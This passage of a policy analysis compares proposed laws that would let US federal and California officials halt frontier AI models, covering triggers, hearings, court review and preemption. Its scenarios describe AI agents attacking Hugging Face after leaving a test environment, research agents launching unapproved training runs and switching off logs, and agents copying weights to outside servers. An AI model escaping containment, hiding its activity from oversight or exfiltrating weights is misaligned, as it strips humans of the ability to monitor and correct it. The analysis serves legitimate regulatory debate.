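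However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so OpenAI could have claimed the exclusion. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might rely on that phrase instead. This is a serious defect in a power intended to deal with loss of control. A short amendment ending the exclusion when a system leaves its test environment would fix it.

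California's trigger is probably the best suited to internal agents. Officials would need compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control. The second condition doesn't require officials to predict 50 casualties, so it would apply more naturally to an event like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage was far below $1 billion and the concern was that about 700 agents took part without authorization.

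### Who decides, and when does a judge see the evidence?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing an investigation, based only on a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, in which case the Secretary must explain the urgency in writing. The order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer.

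The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The hearing takes place inside the department, which must show "adequate evidence" for its order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding.

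A court can examine the evidence only at that point. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., has sole jurisdiction and may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favours the government. Filing a suit does not suspend the order.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and treats five days without a reply as a refusal. The company can then ask a federal appeals court to review the order, which stays in force during both steps. The Act's most useful provision for later investigators requires the company to preserve the model's weights and its records of the system's activity, evidence that a deletion order would destroy.

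Anthropic's draft would instead require Commerce to persuade a judge of the same Washington court before it could block a model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* confirms. California would have officials act first, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction against the order. The report recommends requiring officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the danger passes. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each case and update its guidance.

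The range of measures that a restriction order can impose on an internal model may matter as much as the order's speed. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular people, purposes or means of access, or make the restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. An order could therefore allow research agents to run only without internet access. The bill also addresses what happens to the next model, which the Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica deletion orders leave open. Unless it provides otherwise, an order would extend to any modified version of the named model and to any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

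Officials can use these powers only if they know about the model. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would have to assess risks, including those from internal use, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Anthropic's draft has a similar 72-hour rule for evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and California would require licensed verifiers to give the state their unredacted findings.

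### What would Washington give up?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each give the federal government one new power and take others away. Section 8 of the House bill would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any action that bypassed Section 8.

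This would rule out improvised use of emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act for that purpose. It might not have prevented Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, because Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. To block the letter, a court would have had to find that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The FTC could still issue orders based on stolen data. If Congress passed both bills as written, the AI Kill Switch Act would lose much of its force, because a competing law escapes the exclusivity clause only if it expressly refers to section 8.

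As reported, the bar in Anthropic's draft is wider. It would forbid any other department, agency or officer from suspending development, deployment or internal use, and press accounts mention no limit to cases of catastrophic risk. The full text may be narrower, but if it has no such limit, the bar could prevent the FTC from banning the use of a model built on unlawfully collected data. It is also unclear whether Commerce itself could still use export controls without a judge.

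Some of the proposals would also limit state powers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* lists nearly the same three areas for the company's draft. These areas do not include an emergency stop power, so California could argue that it may still adopt one, but it would lose the licensed verifiers who would supply the evidence. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

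Anthropic's position on overriding state AI laws has shifted with the content of the federal proposal. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Critics dispute whether Anthropic's own draft is strong enough to justify overriding state laws.

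### The objections

Critics of stop powers often object first that they are vague. Nobody can calculate the probability that a research agent will cause 50 deaths, and two honest experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred. The FRONTIER Act does not state how probable the harm must be. Its verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is harder for a model used only in research because most of the benefits lie in the future. The bill responds with procedural requirements. Every order must state what would end it, and if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. This would be a real improvement on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no criteria, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods.

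Tying orders to observable events, such as agents disabling their monitoring or copying weights without permission, would reduce the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this. But a regulator would then have to wait for such an event, and a developer that looked less carefully would find fewer of them.

The Cato Institute objects that the development and use of AI are bound up with expression that the First Amendment protects. It made this argument about the executive's existing powers, but the argument also applies to new ones. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted part of the premise when it held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the code did and not at what it expressed. An order that cuts off research agents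 from the internet is closer to *Corley*. The objection is weaker for a model whose output stays inside one company than for a public chatbot, because halting the chatbot would cut off its answers to millions of people.

Cato also fears that a president would use safety as a pretext to punish a developer for its views. This fear has some basis, since the June order forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models when the company was already in a dispute with the administration. The FRONTIER Act includes protections against this. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders and the reasons for them, and could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts.

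The provisional order remains the weak point, because for up to 45 days a developer could bring only constitutional claims. The bill preserves claims that "this section" or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation for speech. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts do not read a statute as excluding constitutional claims unless Congress makes that clear, so a judge might hear such a claim anyway. It would be simpler to let the district court suspend a provisional order that has no plausible basis.

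The debate about abuse tends to obscure the opposite danger, that an official may decline to use the power. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes President Trump calling the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". If only his Commerce Secretary had the power and did not use it, no other federal official could step in on the ground of catastrophic risk. An exclusive power is therefore safer when states keep a power of their own.

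Stop powers could also harm research, including safety research. A blanket suspension of "development" would have ended the tests of new protections that OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack. The proposals include ways to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act allows orders limited to certain purposes, the AI Kill Switch Act requires action proportionate to the incident, and California's report recommends the least restrictive measure. Only California's wording would require the narrower option. A Secretary using the House bill could suspend everything, and a court might consider that harsh but not arbitrary.

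Anthropic has a conflict of interest because the law it drafted would regulate it. Truthout points out that developers could pay the evaluators who decide whether to report them, though the payment could not depend on the result. The News International notes that 50 casualties and $1 billion are high thresholds, but those figures are weak grounds for suspicion because California's legislature and the House bill's sponsors chose them too. The conflict shows more clearly where the draft differs from the House bill, with a shorter list of causes, a requirement for a judge's prior approval, and a wider bar on other agencies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories have done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, which is a fair judgement on the reported terms.

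The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report, the senators were considering a duty of care under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. This middle option would let the government test a company's precautions without writing them, and ask about an internal model without waiting for an emergency.

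### Use B under two of the proposals

Suppose the Californian company is large enough to need an outside evaluator. The evaluator finds that the research agents have launched training runs that no employee approved and switched off the logs that would have shown them. No outsider has suffered harm, and the agents have not left the company's servers.

**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the evaluator would have to decide whether this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If it found one, it would refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The agents have evaded control, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct, and the Secretary could argue that agents able to hide training runs create a present and material risk of a disaster. After giving the company a short time to respond, the Secretary could bar the agents from launching any run without human approval.

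If the company asked for a hearing on day 10 after service, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, leaving five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on day 45 would run until day 135. Breaking it would cost up to $10 million a day, and managers who wilfully broke it would risk up to 10 years in prison.

The company could move the work to its released model, because the order covers only the models it names and those derived from them. To prevent this, the Secretary would need to name both models and make a finding for each. The order would automatically cover the company's next model if it was developed after the order and trained on text that the agents had written. It would not cover a model that the agents had only designed and that the company trained on other data, although the Secretary could amend the order to add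 it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment if it found one of the listed risks to be imminent. The department would then take the evidence to a judge. As reported, the draft would not require the company to restrict the agents before the judge ruled, though the company might do so voluntarily to strengthen its case.

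The judge would want to know how hidden training runs on the company's own servers could soon kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Commerce would probably lose on these facts. Its chances would improve greatly if the agents had copied the model's weights to an outside server, since a copy beyond the company's control could attack others at any time. But by then an order to the company would not stop the copy.
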